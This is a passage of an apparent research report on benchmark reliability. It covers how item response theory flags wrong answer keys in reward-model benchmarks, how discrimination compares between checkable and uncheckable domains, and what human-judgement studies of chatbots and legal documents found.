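Simply counting how often the ten strongest models miss the key finds 183 wrong keys in the top 200, nearly as many as the 190 that the forced-ceiling comparison finds. The last row matters for anyone who picks pairs by discrimination, because most of the pairs with the very lowest a have wrong keys. Removing those pairs cleans up a benchmark, but further down the list, more and more of the keys are correct.

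Truong and colleagues had earlier flagged items that correlated negatively with the total score or with other items, which is similar to ranking by low r. Human experts reviewed the flagged items on nine benchmarks and confirmed up to 84% of them. That is lower than 95%, but the benchmarks and referees were different.

The referee, GPT-5.4, is a weak point in Land and Bikel's evaluation. Their method flags items on which strong models reject the key, and GPT-5.4 is a strong model reading other strong models' arguments. Refitting everything without GPT-5.4's own responses left the ranking almost unchanged, and precision in the top 100 stayed at 98%. This rules out a direct effect of its responses but not a bias that all strong models share. Land and Bikel also read every item with Δℓ above 0.05, except those in GPQA, and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes endorsed a key when "subjective" would have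 been more accurate.

The method also needs a large panel. Land and Bikel tested smaller panels by keeping every second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth model in order of ability. Precision in the top 100 was 97% with 57 models, 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. These panels still ranged from weak to strong models, so a panel of 29 similar models would probably do worse than 90%. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) instead uses only six models at a time, but 20 responses from each model to every item.

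Benchmark maintainers don't need to run any models to repeat the audit if they already have a response matrix, such as Stanford AIMS Lab's matrix for RewardBench 2.

### Where the bad keys come from

Land and Bikel traced the wrong and disputed keys to three sources. The most common is a mechanical rule for deciding which answer is better. RM-Bench's hard pairs match a short good answer with a long, formatted bad one, to test whether a reward model rewards style over substance. But some of the answers keyed as good are too short to be useful. One prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The keyed answer restates the task in one sentence and contains no code, while the rejected answer contains a working program. Among the hard chat pairs that remained after filtering, 32% were flagged.

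Unit tests are mechanical rules too, and they can miss bugs. In another RM-Bench item, a JavaScript function should return two counts, of even and odd palindromes. One answer puts the counts in round brackets, which in JavaScript returns only the last one. The tests didn't catch this, so the benchmark marks the broken function as the better answer.

Other errors come from an older dataset. One JudgeBench problem asks how far a hawk's prey travels along a curved path as it falls. The correct distance is 209.1 metres, but the key became 198.7 when the problem was turned into a multiple-choice question for MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test. JudgeBench inherited that key and paired an answer of 198.7 with one of 202.7. Both are wrong, but a judge is marked correct only if it chooses 198.7. A key can therefore be wrong even in a checkable domain, where problems have definite, calculable answers.

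The remaining items have no single best answer. One RewardBench pair asks for a slogan for an environmental charity. The keyed slogan is plain ("Saving Our Planet, One Step at a Time") and the rejected one is more poetic. Land and Bikel call the choice purely aesthetic. Yet the pair's Δℓ of 0.141 is close to the 0.158 of the pair about Japanese business etiquette, whose key is factually wrong. A falling curve means that stronger models are more likely to choose the rejected answer. On the etiquette pair, this is probably because they are more accurate about the facts, but on the slogan pair they may just share a stylistic preference.

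Items of this kind are more common further down the ranking, which explains much of the drop in precision after the top 200. They also occur outside creative writing. Every item Land and Bikel reviewed from the MATH test lists the same answer twice in different notation, such as "20" and "20%".

### What the fit implies about reward models

Land and Bikel also looked for uneven abilities by holding the fitted item parameters constant and estimating each model's ability separately on each of the 32 subsets. Reward models did better than their own average on the preference benchmarks, especially RewardBench 2 and the safety pairs in RM-Bench, and worse on GSM8K and MATH. The differences are modest, typically 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of ability across all the models.

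Land and Bikel summarise this as reward models specialising in stylistic preference over factual knowledge. The result doesn't fully support that summary, because more than half of the items in the preference benchmarks are mathematics or code. The test format may explain part of the gap. On the factual tests, general models could write out their reasoning before choosing an option, while reward models had to score each option as if it were a complete reply. A reward model trained on full replies could do badly on bare options even if it contained the relevant knowledge.

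Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which scores high on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, agreed with the answer key on 78% of the flagged preference items, compared with 38% for the other reward models. Agreeing with a wrong key raises a model's benchmark score, so some of Skywork's lead may come from errors in the benchmarks. Reward models showed no such pattern on the factual tests.

Land and Bikel's two explanations are that benchmark items may have leaked into the training data or that the developers may have tuned the model too closely to public benchmarks. They couldn't check for leaks because the training data isn't public. They describe the high agreement as a reason to investigate rather than as proof.

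The developers' account makes a simple leak less likely. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that they collected 40 million public preference pairs and trained the standard models on 26 million of them. They removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt, then searched whole pairs for runs as short as five words and found no further contamination. These checks should catch copied text but could miss paraphrases. They chose between versions of the reward model by accuracy on their own human-checked pairs, but also tracked benchmark scores during curation, so tuning towards the benchmarks remains possible.

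Liu and colleagues trained another 8-billion-parameter model on the same 26 million pairs, based on Qwen3 instead of Llama. It scored 82.6% on RM-Bench, compared with 92.8% for the Llama version. If the shared data had contained the benchmark's keys, both models would probably have learned them. Running the Qwen3 version on the flagged items would be a good test of the leak explanation.

RM-Bench also supplies 374 of the 503 preference items with Δℓ above 0.05, the cut-off Land and Bikel use to compare models on flagged items. The 78% therefore depends mostly on one benchmark with an unusual labelling rule. A reward model that had learned to give long, formatted answers lower scores would match many of RM-Bench's wrong keys even if they were not in its training data.

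Overlap with a benchmark doesn't always raise scores, either. An earlier Skywork dataset contained about 5,000 prompts that matched prompts in RewardBench. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) removed the affected pairs and retrained two reward models, and the scores rose slightly, from 92.5 to 93.1 and from 93.8 to 94.3.

### When strong models share a mistake

The forced-ceiling comparison depends on stronger models being more likely to prefer the better answer, which isn't true of some questions in GPQA Diamond. Land and Bikel treated all the test's keys as correct because two experts had to answer each question correctly before it was included. The comparison still flagged six of the 165 questions. On these, weak models answered almost at random and strong models converged on the same plausible wrong option. For example, the key to a question about the ratio of silicon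 atoms in two stars is about 12.6, and the most popular other answer was about 3.9. These responses look just like responses to an item with a wrong key, so someone who knows the subject has to check the flagged items.

Only one of the six was in the top 200, but shared mistakes are common elsewhere. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models are more likely to share their errors, which is a problem for a method that relies on agreement among the strongest models. Shared errors are harder to spot in preference pairs. With four options, we can check whether the models that missed the key chose the same answer,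 but a pair has only one other answer to choose.

Shared errors also make the evidence for each flag look stronger than it is. In the example with 40 weak and 60 strong models, the responses are about five billion times as probable under the falling curve as under the flat one, but only if all 100 models respond independently. Land and Bikel left out models so that no two had results correlated at 0.8 or more. The highest remaining correlation was 0.78, which still allows a lot of overlap.

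Placing every model on a single ability scale can also produce false flags. Truong and colleagues show that when one ability drives all the responses, every sound item should correlate positively with the total score. This can fail when the responses depend on several abilities. For instance, if a skill helps on most items but hurts on a few, an item with a correct key can have a falling curve.

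## Checkable and uncheckable domains compared

Land and Bikel were looking for bad keys, but the first stage of their fit also gave one discrimination, a, for each subset of each benchmark. All the values come from the same 114 models and share one ability scale, so checkable domains can be compared directly with the rest. Checkable pairs have higher discrimination on average. The style of the answers and the fitting procedure also affect the numbers, so it is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from checkability.

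### Discrimination by type of key

The audit covers 25 subsets of preference items. In 13 of them, the key is based on a unit test, a known answer, or a program that checks whether a response follows an instruction. In the other 12, it is based on someone's judgement or on how the developers produced the answers. Land and Bikel list the basis of each key but don't sort the subsets this way, so the grouping is this report's. The unweighted mean discrimination is 11.1 for the checkable subsets and 7.1 for the others, and the medians are 10.4 and 7.4. The seven subsets with the highest discrimination are all checkable.

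The table shows the 13 subsets from JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The "items used" are those from which Land and Bikel estimated a.

| Subset | Basis of the key | Items used | Discrimination a |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checkable** | | | |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | Known answer | 53 of 66 | 15.0 |
| JudgeBench, mathematics | Known answer | 34 of 44 | 14.7 |
| JudgeBench, coding | Unit tests | 36 of 37 | 14.6 |
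| RewardBench, reasoning | Unit tests; graded solutions | 1,049 of 1,346 | 10.7 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | Program checks a constraint | 82 of 112 | 9.8 |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | Majority vote, checked by hand | 127 of 149 | 8.6 |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | Known answer | 67 of 102 | 8.4 |
| **Other** | | | |
| RewardBench 2, focus | Rejected answers deliberately off-topic | 333 of 407 | 9.9 |
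| RewardBench, safety | Expected refusal or reply, checked by hand | 310 of 583 | 8.1 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | GPT-4 scores; planted deviations from the prompt | 320 of 443 | 7.4 |
| RewardBench, chat | Existing preferences, checked by hand | 123 of 280 | 6.6 |
| RewardBench 2, safety | GPT-4o applies a rubric, with checks by hand | 292 of 337 | 5.8 |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | Two language models agree | 310 of 380 | 3.6 |

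These values are far above the a = 2 of the sharp pair in the earlier example, partly because a measures steepness per standard deviation of ability in the panel, and the panel is broad, ranging from a model with 0.8 billion parameters to frontier models. The curve rises from 10% to 90% of the way between its floor and ceiling over 0.40 standard deviations when a = 11.1, and over 0.62 when a = 7.1.

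At θ = b, a response to the steeper item gives (11.1/7.1)² = 2.4 times as much information. But the steeper item is informative over a narrower range of abilities. The information curve's height is proportional to a² and its width to 1/a, so for test-takers spread evenly along the scale, the steeper item gives only 1.6 times as much information on average.

Weighting each subset by its number of items used doesn't change the gap much, giving means of 10.6 and 7.2. RewardBench 2's factuality items and RM-Bench's three chat subsets could also count as checkable because they concern matters of fact, although no test or reference answer determined their keys. Moving all four to the checkable group changes the means to 10.0 and 7.3.

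JudgeBench raises the checkable mean more than its size warrants. Without it, the mean falls to 10.1. Three of the five highest values come from JudgeBench subsets with only 123 items used between them. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes JudgeBench as a test of objective correctness rather than subjective preference, so it has no uncheckable subset for comparison. Its high values could reflect something other than checkability, such as how its developers chose the answers.

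Comparing subsets within a benchmark avoids that problem. In RewardBench, the reasoning subset has a discrimination of 10.7, and the other three range from 6.6 to 8.1. In RewardBench 2, however, the focus subset has the highest discrimination, even though no program can check which of its answers are better. Malik and colleagues had a language model rewrite each prompt slightly, then used answers to the altered prompt as the rejected ones, which therefore miss the point of the original question. The developers controlled what was wrong with the rejected answers, and the resulting items separate models slightly better than the benchmark's mathematics items do.

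The 12 uncheckable subsets are also far from a representative sample of subjective questions. Malik and colleagues chose tests of accuracy because answer keys based on human or model preferences are partly subjective. In the safety subset, they also tried to be conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do. For *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) took their chat prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, and removed 286 that were unrelated to factual knowledge, such as "How are you feeling today?"

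RewardBench's chat subset comes closest to testing taste. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) traces the subset's pairs to MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, with labels verified by hand. But according to Land and Bikel, for the AlpacaEval pairs the developers picked two models with very different win rates and labeled the stronger model's answer as better. The comparison between checkable and uncheckable domains is therefore mostly between two ways of establishing that an answer is faulty. It largely leaves out pairs like the condolence note, where both answers are sound and people differ in taste.

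### The effect of style in RM-Bench

RM-Bench supplies the other 12 subsets, and its design makes it possible to separate the subject of a pair from the style of its answers. For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues sampled several answers from GPT-4o and kept one correct and one incorrect answer per prompt. For chat, they inserted factual errors into good answers. For safety, they paired helpful replies with needless refusals, or proper refusals with harmful replies.

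GPT-4o's original answers tended to be long and formatted with headings and lists. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o make a second version of each answer without the formatting, then a third by summarising the second. Three versions of the better answer and three of the worse one give nine pairings per prompt. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes how these pairings divide into three splits. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the easy split, the same style as the worse answer in the normal split, and the plainer style in the hard split.

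| Domain | Easy: better answer more elaborate | Normal: same style | Hard: better answer plainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 6.6 | 8.8 | 15.0 |
| Mathematics | 7.0 | 10.4 | 14.2 |
| Chat | 5.2 | 9.9 | 8.3 |
| Safety | 4.9 | 8.0 | 7.4 |

When the styles match, checkability makes little difference. Code and mathematics average 9.6 and chat and safety average just under 9.0, though chat is higher than code. The gap is wide only in the hard split, where code and mathematics average 14.6 and chat and safety average 7.9.

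One reason may be that the hard split tests more than the ability to spot a mistake. Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on ordinary preference data. It got 87.6% of the easy pairs right, 70.6% of the normal ones and 42.4% of the hard ones. They then retrained it with the training pairs reweighted to reduce its bias toward length and formatting. Its hard score rose to 56.6% and its easy score fell to 73.6%, but its normal score barely changed, at 69.1%. The reward model had become less sensitive to style without getting better at telling good answers from bad ones of the same style.

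Hard pairs in code and mathematics can therefore separate models in two ways, if the stronger models both find the mistake and ignore the formatting. In the easy split, the same bias toward style helps weak models choose the right answer, which flattens the curve.

The fit may exaggerate the effect. Land and Bikel fixed the floor at one half in this stage, but a reward model that rewards formatting can score far below one half on hard pairs. A curve with that floor can't fit those scores, so the closest fit stays near one half across the weak models and then rises steeply.

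The shortening also affected the domains very differently. These are the average lengths of the better answers, in tokens (words or parts of words):

| Domain | Original version | Shortest version | Share of length kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 664 | 503 | 76% |
| Mathematics | 720 | 319 | 44% |
| Chat | 423 | 40 | 9% |
| Safety | 385 | 25 | 6% |

Shortening a program still leaves a program, and a shortened solution can still show its working, but a chat answer cut to 40 tokens often no longer does what the user asked. The audit found, for example, a one-sentence "recipe" for escargot. In the most extreme hard pairs, a model must prefer a short answer like this to a full answer of about 489 tokens with a planted error. A capable model could reasonably choose the full answer. Some of the gap in the hard split therefore comes from how the developers shortened the answers, and the gap would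 probably shrink if the short chat answers were still usable.

All 12 RM-Bench subsets come from the same 1,327 prompts, so they are not independent evidence. With only the normal split kept, so that each RM-Bench domain counts once, the overall means are 11.2 for checkable subsets and 7.4 for the others. With JudgeBench also left out, they are 9.7 and 7.4. This more cautious comparison still gives checkable domains the higher mean, but the gap is 2.3 instead of 4.0.

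### What the fitting procedure contributes

Land and Bikel capped the discrimination parameter *a* at 15, and the estimates for JudgeBench's reasoning pairs and RM-Bench's hard code pairs both reached that cap. The best-fitting values for these two subsets could be higher, so the mean of 11.1 for checkable domains may be too low.

The factual tests give reason not to read much into small differences in discrimination. The five levels of the MATH test, from easiest to hardest, have discriminations of 7.6, 9.2, 3.9, 8.8 and 7.4. Level 3's low value probably reflects the fit more than the questions, since level 3 has more than a thousand items and all five levels have the same source, the same kind of answer key and wrong options collected in the same way. Yet the difference of 5.3 between levels 2 and 3 is larger than the gap between checkable and uncheckable preference subsets.

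The seven factual subsets, including GSM8K at 8.3 and GPQA Diamond at 5.4, have an average discrimination of 7.2, about the same as the uncheckable preference subsets. Every factual question is supposed to have one definite answer, but that is evidently not enough for high discrimination. The task also differs, since a model has to solve a factual question itself but can compare two worked answers in a preference pair.

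The ability scale is a more serious complication, because 12,599 of the 16,300 items that set it (77%) are checkable. At least 60% of the 16,300 are mathematics, even without counting the mathematical part of RewardBench's reasoning subset. Steeper items also have more influence on the estimate of θ, and weighting each item by its information at θ = b raises the checkable share to about 86%. The "ability" in this fit is therefore mostly skill at mathematics and code, and a subset that draws on a slightly different skill will get a lower discrimination.

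When curves are this steep, a very small difference in skill is enough. Suppose the safety pairs are exactly as sharp as the checkable ones, with a = 11.1, but depend on a safety skill whose correlation with θ is ρ. Models with the same θ then differ a little in safety skill, and averaging over them flattens the curve. If both skills are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the discrimination measured against θ is approximately

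a′ = aρ / √(1 + a²(1 − ρ²)/2.89).

For ρ = 0.98, a′ is 6.6, so even a correlation that would normally count as near-perfect would account for the whole gap between 11.1 and 7.1. Average discriminations therefore can't show whether uncheckable pairs are worse at separating models by quality or measure something slightly different.

The factuality subset of RewardBench 2 looks like a case of the second kind. Land and Bikel used 82% of its items, meaning that results on those items improved as the models' accuracy on the rest of the subset rose. The items agree with one another reasonably well, but they have the lowest discrimination on the common scale, 3.6. The scores that Malik and colleagues report also suggest that factuality is a separate skill. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from Google, got 89.8% on mathematics and 75.5% on factuality. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a much smaller reward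 model, got 77.6% and 84.6%. On a scale set mostly by mathematics, Gemini would rank higher and its factuality errors would flatten the curve. But two language models supplied the factuality keys, so errors in the keys may also contribute to the low discrimination.

Item selection works in the opposite direction. Before fitting, Land and Bikel dropped 634 of 14,279 checkable items (4.4%), counting the factual tests, and 1,188 of 6,707 others (17.7%), mostly because all the general models agreed on them. Counting only preference items, they dropped 7.3% of the checkable ones. Of the 1,188 others dropped, 933 were safety items, since many safety pairs have a right answer that every model picks.

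They then estimated *a* only from items that tracked the rest of their subset. After both steps, 81% of the checkable preference items remained, compared with 55% of the uncheckable ones and 27% of RM-Bench's easy safety pairs. The mean of 7.1 therefore describes only the roughly half of uncheckable items that remained. Pairs drawn at random from the original benchmarks would probably show a bigger difference between the two groups than the fitted values do.

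The mix of items on the scale thus favours checkable subsets, while the selection favours uncheckable ones. The published averages don't show which effect is larger, but Land and Bikel have released all the models' responses, so other researchers could re-estimate θ with equal numbers of items from each domain. If the gap between domains remained, the pairs themselves would be the more likely explanation.

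### Which tests improve with model size

Comparing preference models of different sizes doesn't depend on this ability scale. If larger models are generally more able, they should do better on a test that separates strong from weak models. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The better answer in each pair was the one with more net votes. They then measured the usual reward-model loss on 12 test sets, which they had divided into three kinds.

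Adversarial tests contain answers with planted errors, or fluent answers that are off-topic or incomplete. Loss on these tests fell steadily with more training data at all three sizes.

The six objective tests cover code, mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following, and are scored against known answers or by automatic checks. The smallest model didn't improve on any of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on harder ones, including a coding test and GPQA. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six.

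Subjective tests used votes from Chatbot Arena, ratings by trained annotators, and judgments by GPT-4. On these tests, loss soon stopped falling or rose with more training, and the models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters did about equally well.

The contrast between objective and subjective tests is consistent with the idea that checkable pairs separate models better. The adversarial results complicate this idea because two of the three adversarial sets come from RM-Bench's chat pairs and RewardBench's hard chat pairs, which belong to the uncheckable group above. Wang and colleagues used only the original RM-Bench answers, so both answers in a pair had the same elaborate style. Chat pairs also did well in Land and Bikel's fit when the styles matched. A known flaw in one answer seems to help separate models even if no program can detect it.

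Wang and colleagues suspect that the subjective results are poor because the preference models and the people or models behind the keys have different preferences. A verdict can depend on usefulness, relevance, brevity and other qualities, and people weigh these differently. As the preference models grew and were trained on more data, their choices depended less on length and formatting. Voters and GPT-4 continued to favour those features, so a preference model that gave them less weight would disagree with the keys more often.

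To test this, they fitted a formula that predicted each verdict from the gap between the two scores and differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. After this adjustment for style, the 72-billion model beat the 7-billion one on the subjective tests, except on GPT-4's verdicts, where it was slightly behind. Results on the trained annotators' ratings hardly changed, perhaps because they had followed strict guidelines. Style therefore partly explains why size didn't seem to help. Even after the adjustment, more training data brought no improvement, and Wang and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

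Another experiment supports their explanation. They had the preference models pick the best of 256 answers to each prompt, then had a judge assess the picks. On Arena-Hard, whose judge is told to value concise answers, results improved with more training pairs, up to about 10 million. On AlpacaEval, whose judge is simply told to pick the best output from a human perspective, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after only 0.6 million pairs. Both tests use a language model as the judge, so the judge's criteria can determine whether a better-trained preference model looks better.

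Loss penalises overconfidence as well as wrong choices, so it can rise even if a model isn't choosing worse answers. Suppose a model agrees with a noisy key on 65% of pairs. If it always scores its preferred answer 1 point above the other, the average loss is 0.66. If that gap grows to 3 points and the choices stay the same, the loss rises to 1.10. This could explain some of the increase on subjective tests, but not the lack of progress in the style analysis, where the formula also rescaled the score gap and so corrected for overconfidence.

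The contrast is less extreme when measured by accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter models further on three smaller sets of human preferences and reported accuracy after accounting for style. The table shows the range of gains from the smaller to the larger model across the three training sets.

| Test | Kind | Gain from 7 to 72 billion parameters (percentage points) |
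|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | Subjective | 1.8 to 3.1 |
| MATH | Objective | 2.9 to 5.5 |
| Code (MBPP-Plus) | Objective | 5.2 to 5.9 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Objective | 8.4 to 9.0 |

Human votes separate the two sizes, but less than the objective tests do. With two of the three training sets, mathematics, the clearest example of a checkable domain, gains only about 0.7 points more than human votes.

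The study offers some evidence against the objection that training on StackExchange, a technical forum, should help most with technical tests. In a smaller trial with 800,000 pairs per source, a model trained only on the mathematics board predicted Chatbot Arena votes with 62.9% accuracy, compared with 62.8% for one trained on all of StackExchange and 55.1% for one trained on Reddit, which has a broader range of conversation. Still, all these models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and three sizes are much weaker evidence about discrimination than a matrix of 114 models.

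### Differences among subjects with fixed keys

Discrimination also varies widely within checkable domains. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) fitted the two-parameter curve to 29 models' answers to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by subject experts. These are exam questions with fixed answers, not preference pairs. The median discrimination was 2.63 in computer science and AI, 0.77 in engineering, and 1.49 across all subjects.

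Median discrimination is thus 3.4 times as high in computer science as in engineering, while the ratio between the checkable and uncheckable subsets in the audit is 1.6. Only the ratios are comparable, since the two studies used different models and versions of the curve. The engineering median is also based on only 18 questions. With 29 models, the fit was so unstable that 14% to 26% of all questions got a discrimination above 5, which the researchers reduced to 5. The values changed when they started the fit from different random points, but the most and least discriminating subjects stayed the same.

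Difficulty probably explains much of the low value for engineering. It was the hardest subject, with an average accuracy of 13% and a median difficulty of 1.65, while most of the models had abilities between −1.14 and −0.26. If nearly every model is guessing, a right answer is weak evidence of which one is stronger. The two-parameter curve also has no minimum accuracy for guessing, although the questions have between 2 and 21 options, so lucky guesses by weak models make the curve for a hard question look flatter than it is.

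The researchers also checked whether the subjects measure separate abilities. Response patterns were hardly more alike for questions from the same subject than for questions from different subjects, which suggests that one general ability explains most of the results. But the ranking of models changed more from subject to subject than a single ability would predict. The median rank correlation between subjects was 0.43, compared with an average of 0.68 in simulations with only one ability. So even among exam subjects with fixed answer keys, some of the differences in discrimination may arise because the subjects test slightly different skills.

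The engineering questions can still help compare strong models despite their low median discrimination. About 69% of their information lies above θ = 0, where only the two or three best models in the sample are located, compared with about 42% for mathematics. Keeping only the questions with the highest discrimination would tend to remove engineering, even though it has the largest share of its information at the top of the scale of any subject.

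## When people judge: ethics, legal writing and music

Land and Bikel's audit and the WorldPM experiments tested language models. Studies of human judges show that a checkable answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for a pair to separate better from worse. Lawyers can often pick the better of two memos even when no reference answer exists. Listeners asked which of two songs a machine made often do no better than chance, although the question has a correct answer. When people compare two chatbots on ethics, most choose neither.

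### Ties on trust and ethics

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 chatbots. They recruited participants for the study, called HUMAINE, through the research platform Prolific and balanced the sample across 22 strata defined by country, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and talked to two anonymous chatbots side by side for at least three turns. Every message went to both chatbots, so neither got easier questions.

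Participants then picked a winner or declared a tie on five dimensions: task performance and reasoning; communication style; fluidity of the interaction; trust, ethics and safety; and overall winner. The first four came from a pilot in which 514 people rated chatbots on 30 qualities, many of which were positively correlated.

The researchers analysed the verdicts with a Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, which adds ties to the Bradley–Terry model:

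P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z, where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν.

Here η is chatbot A's lead on one dimension, adjusted for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. The tie parameter ν has one value per dimension, and two equally good chatbots tie with probability ν/(2 + ν). Petrova and colleagues found a tie rate of 65% for trust, ethics and safety, which corresponds to a ν of about 3.7, and a rate of 10% for the overall winner, which corresponds to about 0.22. They use this difference to measure how well each dimension discriminates. The difference can't come from different chatbots or topics, because the same people judged the same conversations on every dimension.

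Ties reduce the information that verdicts provide. One verdict's information about η is P(A wins) + P(B wins) − (P(A wins) − P(B wins))². For two equal chatbots, this is the share of verdicts that aren't ties, which is 0.35 for trust and 0.90 overall. A tester would need about 2.6 times as many verdicts to measure a small lead on trust as precisely as a lead of the same size overall.

But ν differs from the discrimination a, because when ties are left out, A wins with probability σ(2η), which doesn't depend on ν. The tie parameter describes how often people pick a winner, and the spread of the chatbots' strengths describes how consistently they pick the same chatbots. A dimension needs both few ties and a wide spread to separate chatbots well.

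Petrova and colleagues offer two explanations for the ties on trust. The chatbots may have become about equally safe, or people may find safety hard to judge from this kind of conversation. They lean towards the second, because conversations on freely chosen topics don't reliably bring up ethical questions. Someone who asks two chatbots for a recipe, for example, learns little about which one would respond better to a person in danger. The data support this explanation, since about 72% of the conversations were requests for information, and the most common subjects were health, sport, technology and cooking.

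Models also still differ when asked outright for harmful behaviour. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) reports mean safety scores of 0.776 for closed models and 0.507 for open ones on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit such behaviour. The set of models is different, but such a wide gap makes it unlikely that all chatbots have converged. Petrova and colleagues propose comparing chatbots in staged conversations about sensitive topics. If the tie rate stayed near 65% in those conversations, convergence would become the better explanation.

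Tie rates on the other dimensions don't track how easily a verdict can be checked. Communication style is largely a matter of taste, yet only 17% to 20% of verdicts on it were ties, depending on the participants' age. On task performance and reasoning, the dimension closest to being checkable, ties made up 32% of verdicts from people under 35 and 39% from people aged 55 or over.

### What a tie can mean

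A tie rate is a convenient measure of discrimination because it needs neither an answer key nor a fitted curve, but it is easy to misread. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 106,000 contests between 55 chatbots on Chatbot Arena. Ties were about equally common whatever the gap between the chatbots' ratings, except in the tenth of contests with the largest gaps, where they were slightly rarer. Ties would depend more on the gap if they meant that the two chatbots were equally good.

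The prompt had more influence. GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, but less likely than usual on the most subjective ones. Tie rates alone would therefore suggest that objective prompts discriminate worse than subjective ones, while Land and Bikel's slopes suggest the opposite.

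The two results are compatible because the studies chose their answers differently. A checkable question separates chatbots only if at least one of them makes a mistake. In a live contest, two competent chatbots asked for a sum will both give the right number, so the voter has no basis for choosing between them. In a benchmark pair about the same sum, the developers have made sure that one answer is wrong.

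People rarely declare a tie when choosing an overall winner, but their verdicts are still hard to predict. In an update on HUMAINE with data through June 2026, Prolific reports that its predictions of people's preferences stalled at 66%, which leaves much of what decides an individual verdict unexplained.

### How rankings differ between groups

HUMAINE's rankings also depended on who was judging. On average, a chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places out of 28. The average difference was 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those 55 or over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, did better with older participants.

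These shifts are less dramatic than they look, because many of the lower-ranked chatbots were statistically indistinguishable and a slight change in their estimated strengths can move them several places. Prolific's update estimates that demographics explain about 1% of people's judgements. That is consistent with the shifts in rank, since a small difference in average taste can reorder closely matched chatbots but barely helps to predict any one person's verdict. Participants also chose their own topics, so older people's rankings may differ because they asked about different things rather than because they value different things in an answer.

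### Legal documents with built-in quality gaps

The quality of legal work matters a great deal but is hard to check. Even the outcome of a case is a poor measure of it, because a strong brief can lose when the facts are bad. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore set the quality levels in advance. They had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, carry out 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour. They instructed it to produce excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance, and used the requested level as the answer key.

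Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged the results. On each task, a lawyer either compared the three levels in pairs or scored each document against a rubric, an expert-written list of points to award or deduct.

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgements that favour the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
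| Tasks where the pooled judgements put excellent above good | 83% | 53% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the pooled judgements on a task ranked all three levels in the intended order, and swapping two neighbouring levels lowers it to 0.5. Comparisons did far better than rubrics by this measure, but individual lawyers were much less accurate than the correlation of 0.908 suggests. Each pair of levels on each task received 17 comparisons on average. If every verdict had an independent 66.9% chance of favouring the higher level, the majority of 17 would favour it 93% of the time. At 54.2%, the majority would favour it only 64% of the time. Pooling thus widens a gap of 13 percentage points between individual judgements to about 29.

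The rubrics are the easier method to check because they break quality into specific points that a reader can look for. But two documents tied in about three quarters of the comparisons on a single criterion. Explicit criteria were not enough to separate these documents, though a better rubric might have done so.

The comparisons give little sign that some tasks discriminated much better than others. Two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task agreed 55.3% of the time. Two people who each independently favour the higher level 66.9% of the time would agree 55.7% of the time. Agreement would have been higher if some tasks had separated the levels sharply and others hardly at all. However, the lawyers usually saw different versions of the documents, which could hide differences between particular pairs.

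### How much the built-in gaps explain

Yang and colleagues chose how far apart the levels were. Some methods they rejected, such as using models of different sizes, produced differences that a language-model judge recognised up to 90% of the time. To avoid trivial comparisons, they settled on a method for which GPT-5.4 preferred excellent to good documents in 69 of 100 cases. The lawyers' 66.9% therefore depends on this choice and doesn't estimate how well lawyers can tell legal documents apart in general.

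All six qualities also rose and fell together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but unclear. When Yang and colleagues mixed the levels within a document, GPT-5.4 still did better with comparisons (58%) than with rubrics (45%). They didn't repeat this test with lawyers.

Length is a bigger problem. The higher-level document was the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, and excellent documents were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. To see how much this mattered, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 of their earlier comparisons with the length difference reversed. They kept the excellent document the same and replaced the weaker one with a new version that was longer than the excellent one by about the original difference in words. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

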